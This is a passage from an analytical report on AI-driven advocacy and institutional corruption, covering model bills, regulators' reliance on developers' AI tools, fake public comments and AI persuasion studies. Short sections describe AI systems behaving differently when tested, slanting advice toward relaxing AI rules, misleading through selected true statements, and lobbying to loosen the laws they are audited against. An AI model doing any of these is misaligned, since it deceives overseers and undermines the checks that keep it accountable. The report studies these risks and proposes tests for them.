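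In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation into state legislators who copied bills from outside groups. Reporters used software to compare nearly a million bills with known model bills. Over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills that copied a model almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

This shows how much legislators use outside drafting, but not how much they need it. A legislator with a large staff might copy a bill to save time, and states often copy good laws from one another. Comparing legislators who have different resources gives better evidence. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared their use of model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings businesses together with mostly conservative state legislators. He found that legislators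 with less time and staff relied on the bills more, as one would expect if the bills made up for help they lacked.

AI will make copying harder to detect. A system can reword a model bill for 50 states in an afternoon, and software that looks for shared phrases will find little. An investigator will have to compare what the bills do. If six states all exempt AI models that cost less than $83 million to train, and nobody can explain where that figure came from, the bills probably have a common source even if their wording differs. AI could also reduce reliance on lobbyists, since a legislator with no drafting staff can now use it to produce a first draft herself. But she may then rely on whoever supplies the AI.

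Research on regulatory capture by AI companies, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, still mostly identifies where capture might occur. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on, and nine mentioned the management of information. These opinions don't establish that any agency has been captured, but they suggest that the office should record who first proposed each item on its work programme, because a supplier of free briefings can narrow a rule by never briefing anyone on the problems it would rather avoid.

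### Drafting law with a supplier's AI

In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and most councillors learned this only after the vote. Officials in the United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that they expected AI to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. Kolt cites a January 2026 ProPublica report that the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with AI, and notes that some US federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

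None of these examples shows dependence. Porto Alegre's council could easily have written a law on water meters by itself. The Department of Transportation would be at greater risk of dependence if it drafted most of its rules with one company's model for five years and stopped replacing the lawyers who used to write them.

An institution can come to rely more broadly on a developer's tools than on its briefings. Staff can compare a developer's briefing with a critic's. But if they use the developer's AI system to summarise both, the system's weaknesses also affect how they read the critic. An office that gets 3,000 comments on a rule and reads only the system's summaries depends on the system for what it knows about every comment.

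Different institutions may also unintentionally come to rely on the same few AI models. Kolt expects developers to build agents for legal work on "a small handful of base models", which are large, general AI models that companies adapt for particular jobs, because the leading models perform much better than the rest. In his example, an agent that drafts legislation and another that writes judicial opinions use the same base model, so its values and ways of reasoning influence both the law and its interpretation. He warns of a legal "monoculture" in which agents that look separate make the same mistakes.

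The same thing could happen to an advocate and the office it addresses. A developer's agent might write a submission on the testing rule, and the office's assistant, built on the same base model, might check it. Suppose the submission contains 100 errors and the model overlooks 20 per cent of errors like these. The number that survive depends on how far the checker's blind spots match those of the model that wrote or first reviewed the text:

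| Who checks the submission | Errors that survive |
|---|---|
| The model, once | 20 |
| The model, then a second copy with identical blind spots | 20 |
| The model, then an equally good model with unrelated blind spots | 4 |
| The model, then a weaker model that misses 40 per cent, with unrelated blind spots | 8 |

A weaker but independent checker can therefore be more useful than a second copy of the best one. The benefit would be smaller than the table suggests, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the models share some weaknesses. Models may also favour their own work. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. The study used older models and did not test legal drafting, so an office would need to test its own system.

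The office could plant errors to test whether its assistant misses more mistakes in text from its own base model. Staff might take 20 old submissions, have the assistant's base model rewrite ten and another company's model rewrite the rest, and put two known mistakes in each. If the assistant catches 17 of 20 mistakes in the other company's text but only 9 of 20 in text from its own model, staff should stop using it alone to check work that may come from that model. If it does equally well on both, the office has less reason to worry.

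Two agents that share a base model are not necessarily allies, because the advocate's agent is instructed to argue for a client and the office can tell its own assistant to look for faults. In many cases, these instructions may matter more than the shared model. The concern is greater when a company bound by the rule also supplies the office's tool, because it then has a reason to leave a convenient weakness alone and could update the tool in ways staff would not notice.

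### The withdrawal test

A regulator can assess these kinds of reliance together by asking whether the office could do its work on time and to the required standard if the supplier left. Answering this requires listing the office's main tasks, estimating how long each would take without the supplier, and searching for replacements.

Suppose the testing office's five staff have 500 hours a month between them to assess models, and developers submit three models a month.

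| Source of help | Hours per model | Hours for three models | Can the office keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's briefings | 60 | 180 | Yes |
| A university laboratory | 150 | 450 | Yes, just |
| Nobody | 300 | 900 | No |

If no laboratory were available, the office would depend on the developer, because without the developer it would finish five models every three months while nine arrived, and would fall 16 models behind in a year. If a laboratory could start next week, the office would depend on outside help but not on that developer, who would have much less power over it. A laboratory that needed 18 months to hire people would not count as a replacement, since the office might have to decide on 54 models before the laboratory was ready.

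Estimates like these are easy to get wrong, because staff may say they could manage when they don't want to admit otherwise. A better test is to have two of them assess one model without the briefings and compare their report with one that used the briefings. The comparison should cover the quality of the work as well as the hours, because an office can meet every deadline by approving models it doesn't understand. The test also needs repeating, perhaps once a year, since skills fade and experienced people leave.

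Every office would fail this test for some supplier. The testing office could not work without electricity, and Bruce Cain points out that all legislators depend on many people. Reliance becomes a problem when the supplier also has a stake in the office's decisions, and the electricity company has no stake in which models pass. The record from the second check already lists the companies that the office should not depend on, so the regulator needs to run the withdrawal test only on those companies and on anyone they fund.

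No laboratory can replace a developer's internal test results, so an office that needs them will always fail a simple version of the test. How much that failure matters depends on the law. If the developer shares its results voluntarily, the office has a reason to keep it happy. But a developer required by statute to hand over its results in full can't offer them as a favour or lawfully withhold them. A duty to disclose may therefore do more for the office's independence than two extra engineers, though the office would still need engineers to understand the results.

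Failing the test also doesn't prove that the developer has influenced anything. An office may depend completely on a developer and still rule against it every time. The regulator should look for decisions that went against the developer and check what happened next. If the developer lost twice and kept sending briefings of the same quality, that is good evidence that the help came without conditions. If the briefings became late and vague after each loss, the staff have probably learned to expect worse help when they rule against the developer. An office that has never ruled against its developer in 40 decisions provides no such evidence, and the regulator would have to judge whether the developer was right all 40 times.

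An office can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to the office. The Trump administration, for example, tried to cut Anthropic off from government work, an attempt a judge later found unlawful. An agency that had built its drafting around Anthropic's model would have had to start again, even though neither the agency nor the company wanted to part. The withdrawal test helps an office plan for such a loss even when nobody suspects corruption.

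### AI companies' political spending

AI companies now spend enough on politics to make dependence a reasonable worry. Lobbying on AI in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both reached new highs in the first quarter of 2026.

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted lobbyists instead of dollars. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. They found that 3,570 federal lobbyists reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Companies and their trade groups made 82 per cent of the hires, if each lobbyist is counted once for every client. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 such lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and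 Meta 55.

The count includes anyone who mentioned one of these subjects even once, so a hospital's lobbyist who spent an hour on AI counts the same as a developer's lobbyist who spent the year on it. It also misses people who described their work in other words, and any AI agents that lobbied without a registered human. Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. The figures are consistent with that, but they can't show that Congress would have acted with fewer lobbyists.

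Companies and investors on both sides of the argument about regulation have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

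When there is money on both sides, a candidate who loses one side's support can look to the other. But if nobody could win a close race without money from one side or the other, Congress would still depend on the AI industry whichever side won. As in Lesterland, a candidate whose views appealed to neither group of funders, such as one who wanted to stop the training of larger models, would have trouble getting started.

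Election results can't settle whether an institution has come to depend on an advocate. If a committee backs 20 candidates and 17 win, it may have changed those races or picked candidates who would have won anyway. If the sponsor of an AI law survives an expensive campaign against him, his colleagues may still decide they don't want to face one themselves.

National spending totals don't show whether a politician depends on an industry. To find out, an ethics officer would need to know how much of the politician's support comes from the industry and whether the politician could replace it. A gift of $200,000 to a candidate who raises $4 million from many sources is 5 per cent of her budget, and she could probably do without it. The same gift to a state legislator who raises $250,000 is 80 per cent, and losing it might end her career.

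The officer would also need to see conduct change when the money does. Suppose 24 state legislators have promised to co-sponsor the testing bill, 12 of them in close races and 12 in safe seats. An industry committee then announces that it will spend $10 million against supporters of the bill. Within two months, seven of the 12 in close races withdraw their support, compared with one of the 12 in safe seats. None of the seven has gained or lost any money. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a legislator may give donors a hearing partly to stop them from funding an opponent. Fear of the committee's spending would explain this pattern well.

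The seven may instead have withdrawn because voters turned against the bill in the same two months. Legislators in close races listen harder to voters as well as to donors. The officer should check local polls and find out whether the seven gave any new reason for withdrawing. If the bill was still as popular in their districts and nobody had found a new fault in it, she would have fairly strong evidence that the legislators had come to depend on the committee's restraint.

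## Testing for hidden speakers and excluded people

The first four checks assume that officials know whose arguments they are hearing. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency rejected rules on gas heaters after the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages. In the fifth check, a regulator finds out who is actually speaking and whether the process has excluded people it claims to include.

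### Exclusion behind a show of inclusion

Warren (2006), in *Political Corruption as Duplicitous Exclusion*, considers corruption the political disease most likely to thrive in electoral democracies. He starts from a norm of equal inclusion, under which people's chances to influence a decision should match their stakes in it. Corrupt people break this norm while professing to accept it. Thompson explains that Warren also requires corruption to benefit the people included and harm those excluded, or at least give the excluded less than their share of any benefit.

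If the testing office invites public comments on a narrower rule after privately settling the text with a developer, it is engaging in duplicitous exclusion. If the office had announced that it would consult only engineers, patients' groups could still call the exclusion unjust, but Warren would not call it corrupt. The pretence does extra harm because people who think officials are listening have less reason to protest. According to City Ethics, a local government ethics organisation, Warren thinks this definition also explains why the public distrusts government more than the amount of bribery would justify.

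A narrower testing rule might save one developer $40 million and cost two million patients $30 each. Together the patients have more at stake, $60 million, but none of them would spend a day writing a comment to save $30. A regulator can't measure stakes exactly, but it can still use the norm by listing the groups that a rule affects and checking which of them appear in the record. If no patients do, the regulator should ask some for their views.

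The norm of equal inclusion does not suit every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier whose commanders order him to stand and fight. His life is at stake, but nobody thinks this entitles him to a large say in whether to retreat. Similarly, a developer has more at stake than anyone else in the testing office's verdict on its model, but it should have only as much influence over that verdict as its evidence justifies. Equal inclusion is therefore a standard for how the rule is made, but it does not extend to applying the rule to a particular model.

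Thompson mainly objects that Warren makes hypocrisy a condition of corruption. This condition turns attention back to the character and motives of individuals, and it misses officials who mean well but work in a corrupt system. It also suggests that corruption has to be secret, although much institutional corruption happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that corruption need not be secret, using the example of Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, who openly offered politicians and judges a choice between a bribe and a bullet.

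Thompson is right that duplicity should not be a necessary condition for institutional corruption. The developer's free briefings were on the public record, and they still left the testing office unable to do its job. But duplicity is good evidence of corruption when a regulator can observe it, and she often can when speakers are hidden. For example, a letter sent under someone else's name misleads the office about who wrote it, whatever its author intended.

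### Can the official defend the decision in public?

Ceva and Ferretti look at the official instead of the advocate, and ask whether her rationale fits her mandate. An investigator can't read her mind, but he can ask her to publish her reasons and compare them with the mandate. If the head of the testing office writes that the required test flags harmless models, her reason fits the statute, but it doesn't if she writes that 9,000 people sent letters. She would be unlikely to write that the developer's help was too useful to lose.

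This test catches open favouritism that Warren's misses. A committee chair who openly admits that donors get the first meetings is not a hypocrite, but her mandate is unlikely to allow the practice. But the test covers only people who hold office. A company that forges 10,000 letters may have committed fraud, but on this theory it has not committed political corruption unless an official takes part. A regulator looking at AI-driven advocacy therefore needs Warren's theory to assess the senders and Ceva and Ferretti's to assess the recipients.

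### Speaker, consent and volume

Warren's norm suggests three checks on a set of messages:

1. Is the speaker who they seem to be?
2. Did the people named agree to the message?
3. Does the volume push other people out?

None of these tests checks whether AI wrote the text. In 2021 guidance, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, similarly treated mass comments, comments written by software and comments attributed to people who never submitted them as separate problems. It also recommended letting people who find a false comment in their name have it removed from the online record or made anonymous.

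Consent comes in degrees, and AI makes the middle cases more common:

| How the letter came about | What the named person agreed to | How an office should use it |
|---|---|---|
| A resident asks a chatbot for a draft, corrects it and sends it | The whole letter | As her own letter |
| She clicks "I oppose this", and a platform's AI writes a personal letter that she never reads | The position, but not the reasons | Count her as opposed, and disregard any personal details |
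| She enters a prize draw, and a marketing firm signs her name | Nothing | Remove it and tell her |
| An AI agent writes under an invented name | There is nobody to ask | Count no one, but check any new argument |
| An AI agent writes and identifies itself as one | Nobody is named | Count no one, but check any new argument |

The second row is the most troublesome. If the letter describes a son with asthma, an official may treat it as testimony, even though the woman who clicked the button may have no son.

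Hidden speakers also include real organisations with an undisclosed reason to speak, such as a charity that comments after taking a company's grant. The charity agreed to every word, so checking for consent won't reveal the problem, and only asking who is behind the message can help.

The volume check is about the limits of staff time. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, asked colleagues how an agency could find "three or four real human beings" within 48 hours among 30,000 automated comments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). Five staff who each had two eight-hour days and spent 30 seconds on each comment would read 9,600 of the 30,000. If four comments came from real people, the staff could expect to read one of them, perhaps two, and would have about a one in five chance of reading none.

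If the 30,000 comments are copies of one form letter, software can group them in seconds and the problem mostly disappears. But AI can word each letter differently, so matching by wording no longer works. An office can group the comments by argument instead, though it will probably need AI to do so.

A flood of forgeries also harms the genuine comments that officials do read, because each forged letter they discover gives them a reason to doubt the next real one. Warren (2024), in *Democracy and the Corruption of Speech*, argues that democracies work only when they channel conflict into credible speech. He compares the trust this requires to a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground that many people share and anyone can deplete. He was writing about conspiracy theories, but the idea also applies to forged comments.

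### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Fake comments predate modern AI. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments when it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017. Those rules had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

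Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign to support the repeal of net neutrality rules. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, at about 50 cents each, and sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to its internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

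The group hired firms known as lead generators, which collect people's details for marketers. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that six of these firms were supposed to attract real supporters with rewards such as gift cards. Instead, they attached the names of real consumers to comments those people had never approved. One firm used details stolen in a data breach and posted online.

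There was fraud on the other side too. A 19-year-old student in California used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments for net neutrality under fake names. Investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million fake comments on that side. Net neutrality's supporters lost, even though the fake comments in their favor slightly outnumbered the industry's, by about 9.3 million to 8.5 million.

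Both campaigns fail the speaker check, since an industry posed as a grassroots movement and one student posed as millions of people. The industry's campaign also fails on consent. Consent is mostly not an issue in the student's campaign because he used invented people, but he made the public look far more interested than it was. Fake comments outnumbered real ones by about four to one.

The case also supports Thompson's objection to Warren. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they had not broken New York law. It did criticise the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, and three of the lead generators settled with the state for $4.4 million. The companies may have believed that real people had signed up. A test that required hypocrisy about the forged names would clear them, even though millions of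 false comments reached the FCC on their behalf.

None of this shows that fake comments caused the repeal. The phrase "intellectual cover" suggests that the organisers expected the chairman to want the repeal anyway. Ceva and Ferretti would ask whether the FCC could defend the repeal from its mandate without counting comments. A commission with legal and economic arguments for repeal probably could. James's office recommended technical barriers to automated bulk submissions, stronger laws against deceptive comments, and a requirement that advocacy groups confirm that people have consented.

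### Southern California's gas heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people. In 2025 it proposed fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters, along with sales targets for electric models. The district's staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that the rules would prevent almost 2,500 premature deaths.

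Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign against the pollution rules through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the campaign produced more than 20,000 messages, while an agenda item usually gets five or fewer. The board then rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

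AI may not have written any of these comments, although journalists and campaigners have treated the case as the leading example of AI-written comments. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI did not write them, but confirmed that clients were using the writing tool in other campaigns. He declined to explain how the company had generated the messages or found the senders, citing confidentiality agreements.

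There is little evidence on consent. Of the five people who answered the district's cybersecurity team, two confirmed their messages and three denied them. Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten. If the five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing about their messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, or between 3,000 and 19,000 people. The sample was probably not random, since someone who never wrote has more reason to answer. A hundred replies with 60 denials would have narrowed the range to about 50 to 70 per cent. The district decided that it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

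Klink has a reasonable defence if the senders agreed. He said the campaign told people about the costs of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board, which is what a community organiser does. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people from its own database, so 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4 per cent. That isn't obviously too high for people who had taken part in campaigns before. But Klink did not answer questions about who paid, so the campaign falls short on the speaker check even if every sender was willing.

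People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The rules would have passed if two members had switched their votes, so even a small effect could have mattered. Despite its title, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* gives several other possible causes of the rules' defeat. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge such rules in court. Almost 40 local governments opposed them, by Klink's count, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them opponents worried about cost.

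Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, said the rules would penalise people by raising the price of appliances. That reason fits the board's mandate, and its merit doesn't depend on the emails. If another member had voted no because of the 20,000 emails, that vote would be harder to judge. The board includes elected politicians, who may properly care how many people object, but they would have needed to know how many really did.

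### Later campaigns and California's new law

Similar accusations soon followed elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group used a platform called Speak4 against another clean air rule, and ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written letters sent in their names. The group denied using AI. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) reports only dozens of those comments, so the volume check reveals little there, but ten forged letters among a few dozen would be a worse failure of consent than anything known about Southern California. The article also describes a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline in North Carolina, where some people likewise denied knowing about emails sent under their names.

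*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, October 2026) reported on the oil company's gift to the group and on its claim of victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The gift doesn't show that Chevron knew how the group had produced the letters, but an official reading a letter from a worried householder would have wanted to know about the gift. Officials in Ohio have also received apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

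California has responded with Senate Bill 1159, which Cabaldon wrote. It passed its final votes 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records, and became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person has engaged with a government agency.
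- Agencies need not treat messages from AI systems or bots as if they came from people.
- Agencies may use verification tools to find out whether AI is present.
- People may still use AI to help with their own letters, as long as they write about as often as an ordinary person would.

Under California law, an agency has ten days to respond to a public records request, and members of the public have a right to speak at meetings. Cabaldon wanted to make clear that AI is "not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting".

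The law deals well with volume, because officials can set aside automated messages and look for the people. It deals less well with consent, because the ban applies only to someone who uses AI to impersonate a person. In the net neutrality case, marketing firms used people's names without their permission and didn't need modern AI to do it. If Clevinger is right about how CiviClick produced its letters, the ban might not have covered the Southern California campaign either, though other laws on impersonation could. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies.

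The British service Objector.ai would be harder to classify. It finds grounds for objecting to a local planning application and writes a formal objection. If a real neighbour pays for the objection and signs it, the service passes the tests for speaker and consent. A council that receives 300 expert-sounding objections to every block of flats may still have a serious problem, but the neighbours are entitled to object, so the proper remedy is a faster way to handle objections.

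### How well AI-written advocacy works

In the best-known early experiment, in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models, wrote the rest. The emails covered six subjects, including gun control and health care. Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of the AI-written ones.

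At those rates, a campaign could replace 1,000 human letters with about 1,120 AI letters and get as many replies. The experiment measured only whether offices replied, and an office may send a polite reply without thinking hard about the letter. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current models write far better than GPT-3 and can hold a conversation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasive 19 AI models were in conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to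 make them less accurate.

In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and co-authors found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more striking because people had to give up money rather than just tell a researcher they had changed their minds.

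Neither result applies directly to the testing office. An official there can consult colleagues, a statute and other people's submissions, and she may spend months on a decision. But a legislator's assistant who has one afternoon to learn about AI testing is more like the people in these experiments, and he may well spend that afternoon talking to a chatbot.

### When every statement is true

Suppose the developer's AI system identifies itself, names its client and makes only true statements, and half the committee changes its mind. This doesn't seem to fail any of the tests, because the speaker is genuine, nobody's name has been misused, and each reason given is relevant. A good advocate is supposed to be persuasive, and officials who reject an argument because it convinced them have no better way to decide.

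True statements can still mislead if they are selected to leave others out. Suppose the developer has run the required test 100 times, and it worked properly 80 times and raised a false alarm 20 times. An AI system could describe the 20 false alarms accurately and vividly without mentioning the other 80 runs. If only the developer has the full results, nobody else can answer the argument, so it fails the merits test even though every sentence in it is true. The remedy is to ask for all 100 results.

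A system might also be so skilled at arguing that officials can infer little from its success about who is right. An office can test for this by having the same system argue both sides. Suppose 20 undecided outside reviewers hear the case for narrowing the rule, and another 20 hear the case against. If 12 in each group come to agree with the case they heard, the system's skill mostly explains why they were persuaded. If 12 are persuaded to narrow the rule but only three are persuaded to keep it, the arguments for narrowing are probably better, or at least easier to make.

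When only one side can afford such a system, even true and open persuasion may breach Warren's norm of equal inclusion, because influence will depend on money instead of on what people have at stake. Warren wouldn't call this corruption, since nobody pretends otherwise. Thompson would ask whether the developer got its hearing in return for something the committee needed. If it didn't, the committee still has an inequality to correct, which it could do by giving the patients' group the same system and the same amount of time.

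### A voice for people without lobbyists

That remedy points to the strongest argument for AI-driven advocacy. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of Senate Bill 1159 that AI already helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request information, and that it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. A night-shift nurse with asthma had as much at stake in Southern California's heater rules as most people who spoke at the meeting. She could not easily have attended, or read the technical documents alone, but she could have asked an AI system what the rules meant for her and submitted a one-page comment.

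By Warren's standard this is a clear gain, because it gives influence to people who had a stake but no voice. Kreps and Kriner's result is encouraging by that standard, because if legislators answer AI-written letters almost as often as others, a constituent who needs help with writing loses little by using AI.

The gain depends on how officials read what they receive. Suppose an office has time to read 500 comments closely. Before AI, it received 200 from companies and 100 from residents, and read them all. Now it receives 4,000 from companies and 1,000 from residents. If staff pick 500 at random, they will read about 100 from residents, the same as before, even though residents sent ten times as many. If staff group the comments by argument and read a few good examples of each, they can still notice a point that only one resident made. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was concerned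 about the first outcome when it warned in an analysis that AI-generated comments could drown out "the voices of the actual public".

Measures against fakes can also shut people out. An agency that demands a passport number will lose commenters who fear their employer or the immigration authorities. AI detectors are worse. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer tools may do better, but an agency that discarded comments because a detector flagged them would silence some of the people whom AI helps most.

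A confirmation message avoids most of this. The office emails or texts each sender a copy of the comment, asks whether she agreed to it, and includes a phone number for people who prefer to call. Someone could still confirm thousands of comments from fake addresses, so staff should also call a random sample of senders. The office doesn't ask who wrote the comment, so a resident who used a chatbot can truthfully answer yes.

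## When the AI system is bound by the rule it argues about

People try to change rules that bind them, as drivers do with speed limits, landlords with rent control and prisoners with prison conditions. A legislature that refused to listen to them would know less about how its laws work. US law protects such advocacy even when the motive is entirely selfish, as it did for the railroads in *Noerr*. So a regulator applying the sixth check can't find corruption just because an AI system argues against a rule that limits it. She has to ask whether the system differs from a driver or a landlord in a way that matters.

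The law does not yet bind an AI system the way it binds a driver. The testing rule binds the developer, which would pay any fine, although the rule also affects whether anyone may use the system. *Law-Following AI* proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. Until a legislature does so, most AI-driven advocacy on such rules will reflect the developer's interest, which is an ordinary one, like a landlord's.

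Four differences might still justify treating the system more strictly. It has no vote or recognised right to petition, its aims may not match anyone's, it can act on a huge scale, and the law it helps to change may be the standard people use to judge whether it is safe.

### No vote and no right to petition

Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems are not currently legal persons, and that designing them to obey the law doesn't necessarily require giving them rights. No US court has recognised an AI system's own right to petition the government.

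An AI system's lack of a vote is little reason to object to its arguing about a rule that binds it. Children, foreign residents and companies can't vote in US federal elections either, and all of them may write to Congress. The lack of a vote does matter when a legislator is counting how many voters oppose the rule, because the system's opposition adds nothing to that count. But its evidence about whether the required test works is still as good as the data behind it.

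A bigger problem is how to hold an AI agent responsible if it lies on its own initiative. A prosecutor can charge a company that lies to a federal agency, and a lobbyist caught lying may lose her clients, but it is much less clear what anyone could do to the agent. Kolt considers sanctions such as disabling the agent, confiscating its assets or altering it, and finds three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat of sanctions would deter an agent.

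When an agent speaks for a client, the client has a right to petition and can be held responsible for what the agent sends. An office can still read a message from an agent that speaks for nobody, but it should check the claims more carefully because nobody has risked anything by making them.

### Aims that nobody chose

An official who hears from a landlord knows roughly what the landlord wants and can allow for it. An AI system's aims may be harder to identify. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current training techniques frequently fail in leading models and give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will do what its principal intends. A system might therefore argue for something that neither its user nor its developer wants.

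This can happen unintentionally. In 2024, after Google adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, Gemini produced racially diverse images when users requested German soldiers of 1943. Google said it hadn't intended this. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite studies in which chatbots' stated political views came closest to the centre left. If a similar unintended slant affected how a system wrote about AI regulation, it could appear in the drafts of thousands of clients who never asked for it.

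Nay separates two dangers. One is an AI system that develops its own goals and lobbies for policies that threaten people's survival. The other is a slow drift, in which many uncoordinated AI lobbying tools push policy towards results that look like what citizens want but aren't. The drift can happen without any AI system having its own goals, so a regulator can't rule it out by showing that no system is scheming.

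She can check for bias by comparing the system's advice on rules that bind AI with its advice on rules that don't. For example, she could give it 30 proposed rules on AI and 30 on medical devices, matched as closely as possible for costs and benefits, and ask which ones a legislature should relax. If it picks 21 of the AI rules but only 12 of the others, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI rules may be worse, however, so she should also put the same question to independent experts and other companies' systems. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence than finding one, because AI agents can often recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Kolt notes.

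Human lobbyists are rarely neutral, so bias alone doesn't make advocacy corrupt. The harm comes when people treat a biased system as an impartial adviser. A legislator's assistant who asks a chatbot to explain the testing bill is less likely to watch for bias than one who asks the developer's lobbyist.

### One system advising every side

In the same week, one AI system can help the developer write its submission on a bill, help a charity answer it, brief the legislator's assistant and discuss the bill with voters. Large companies and trade groups already reach millions of people, but it is more unusual for a single adviser to do all of this.

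Suppose 50 million people use the system and 2 per cent of them ask about the testing bill in a month. That makes a million conversations, or about 2,300 for each of the 435 US House districts. If a slight slant in the answers changes one mind in 200, it changes about 11 per district, probably too few for a politician to notice. If it changes one in ten, the total is 230 per district. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that larger effects are possible when a system is trying to persuade, but most people who ask about a bill want an explanation.

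The reward for changing a rule also grows with the number of AI agents that follow it. If most AI agents followed the law, one court ruling could change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single federal trial judge with this power, and expect pressure on the courts to grow with the stakes. They suggest that a panel of judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Random selection would make it harder for an advocate to influence a judge in advance, but legislatures have no obvious equivalent, because committee chairs are publicly known.

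Making a sound argument to many people does not make it corrupt. If the required test flags harmless models, that remains true whether a regulator receives one message about it or a million. For a regulator, scale mostly worsens other problems, such as an office's dependence on one supplier or the crowding out of residents' comments.

### When the law is also the test of safety

A carmaker that lobbies for looser exhaust limits is also trying to change a standard that regulators apply to its products, but people can still measure air pollution whatever the law allows. Proposals for law-following AI rely on law more heavily, because the system would learn from it how to treat people. Developers would train the system to obey the law, and evaluators would then check whether it does. If the system's advocacy weakens the law, the training target and the test both weaken, and the system still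 passes.

Suppose the law allows a medical AI system to miss one dangerous illness in every 1,000 cases, which is about what the public would accept. AI-driven advocacy helps persuade the legislature to raise the limit by 20 per cent a year. After five years, the limit is about 2.5 in 1,000. If the system always performs just within the limit, it passes every annual audit, even though the rate of missed illnesses has more than doubled.

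Nay argues that AI should "stop short" of making law. He sees law as information about what people value. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, shows something about how much risk people will accept for convenience. He thinks legislation is a better guide than opinion polls because polls cover only mainstream issues and their results depend heavily on wording, whereas legislators can lose their jobs if they misjudge the public. AI systems could learn how to behave from legislation. But if AI has helped write it, later systems will be learning partly from earlier ones, which could corrupt what Nay regards as the only democratically legitimate way to align AI with society.

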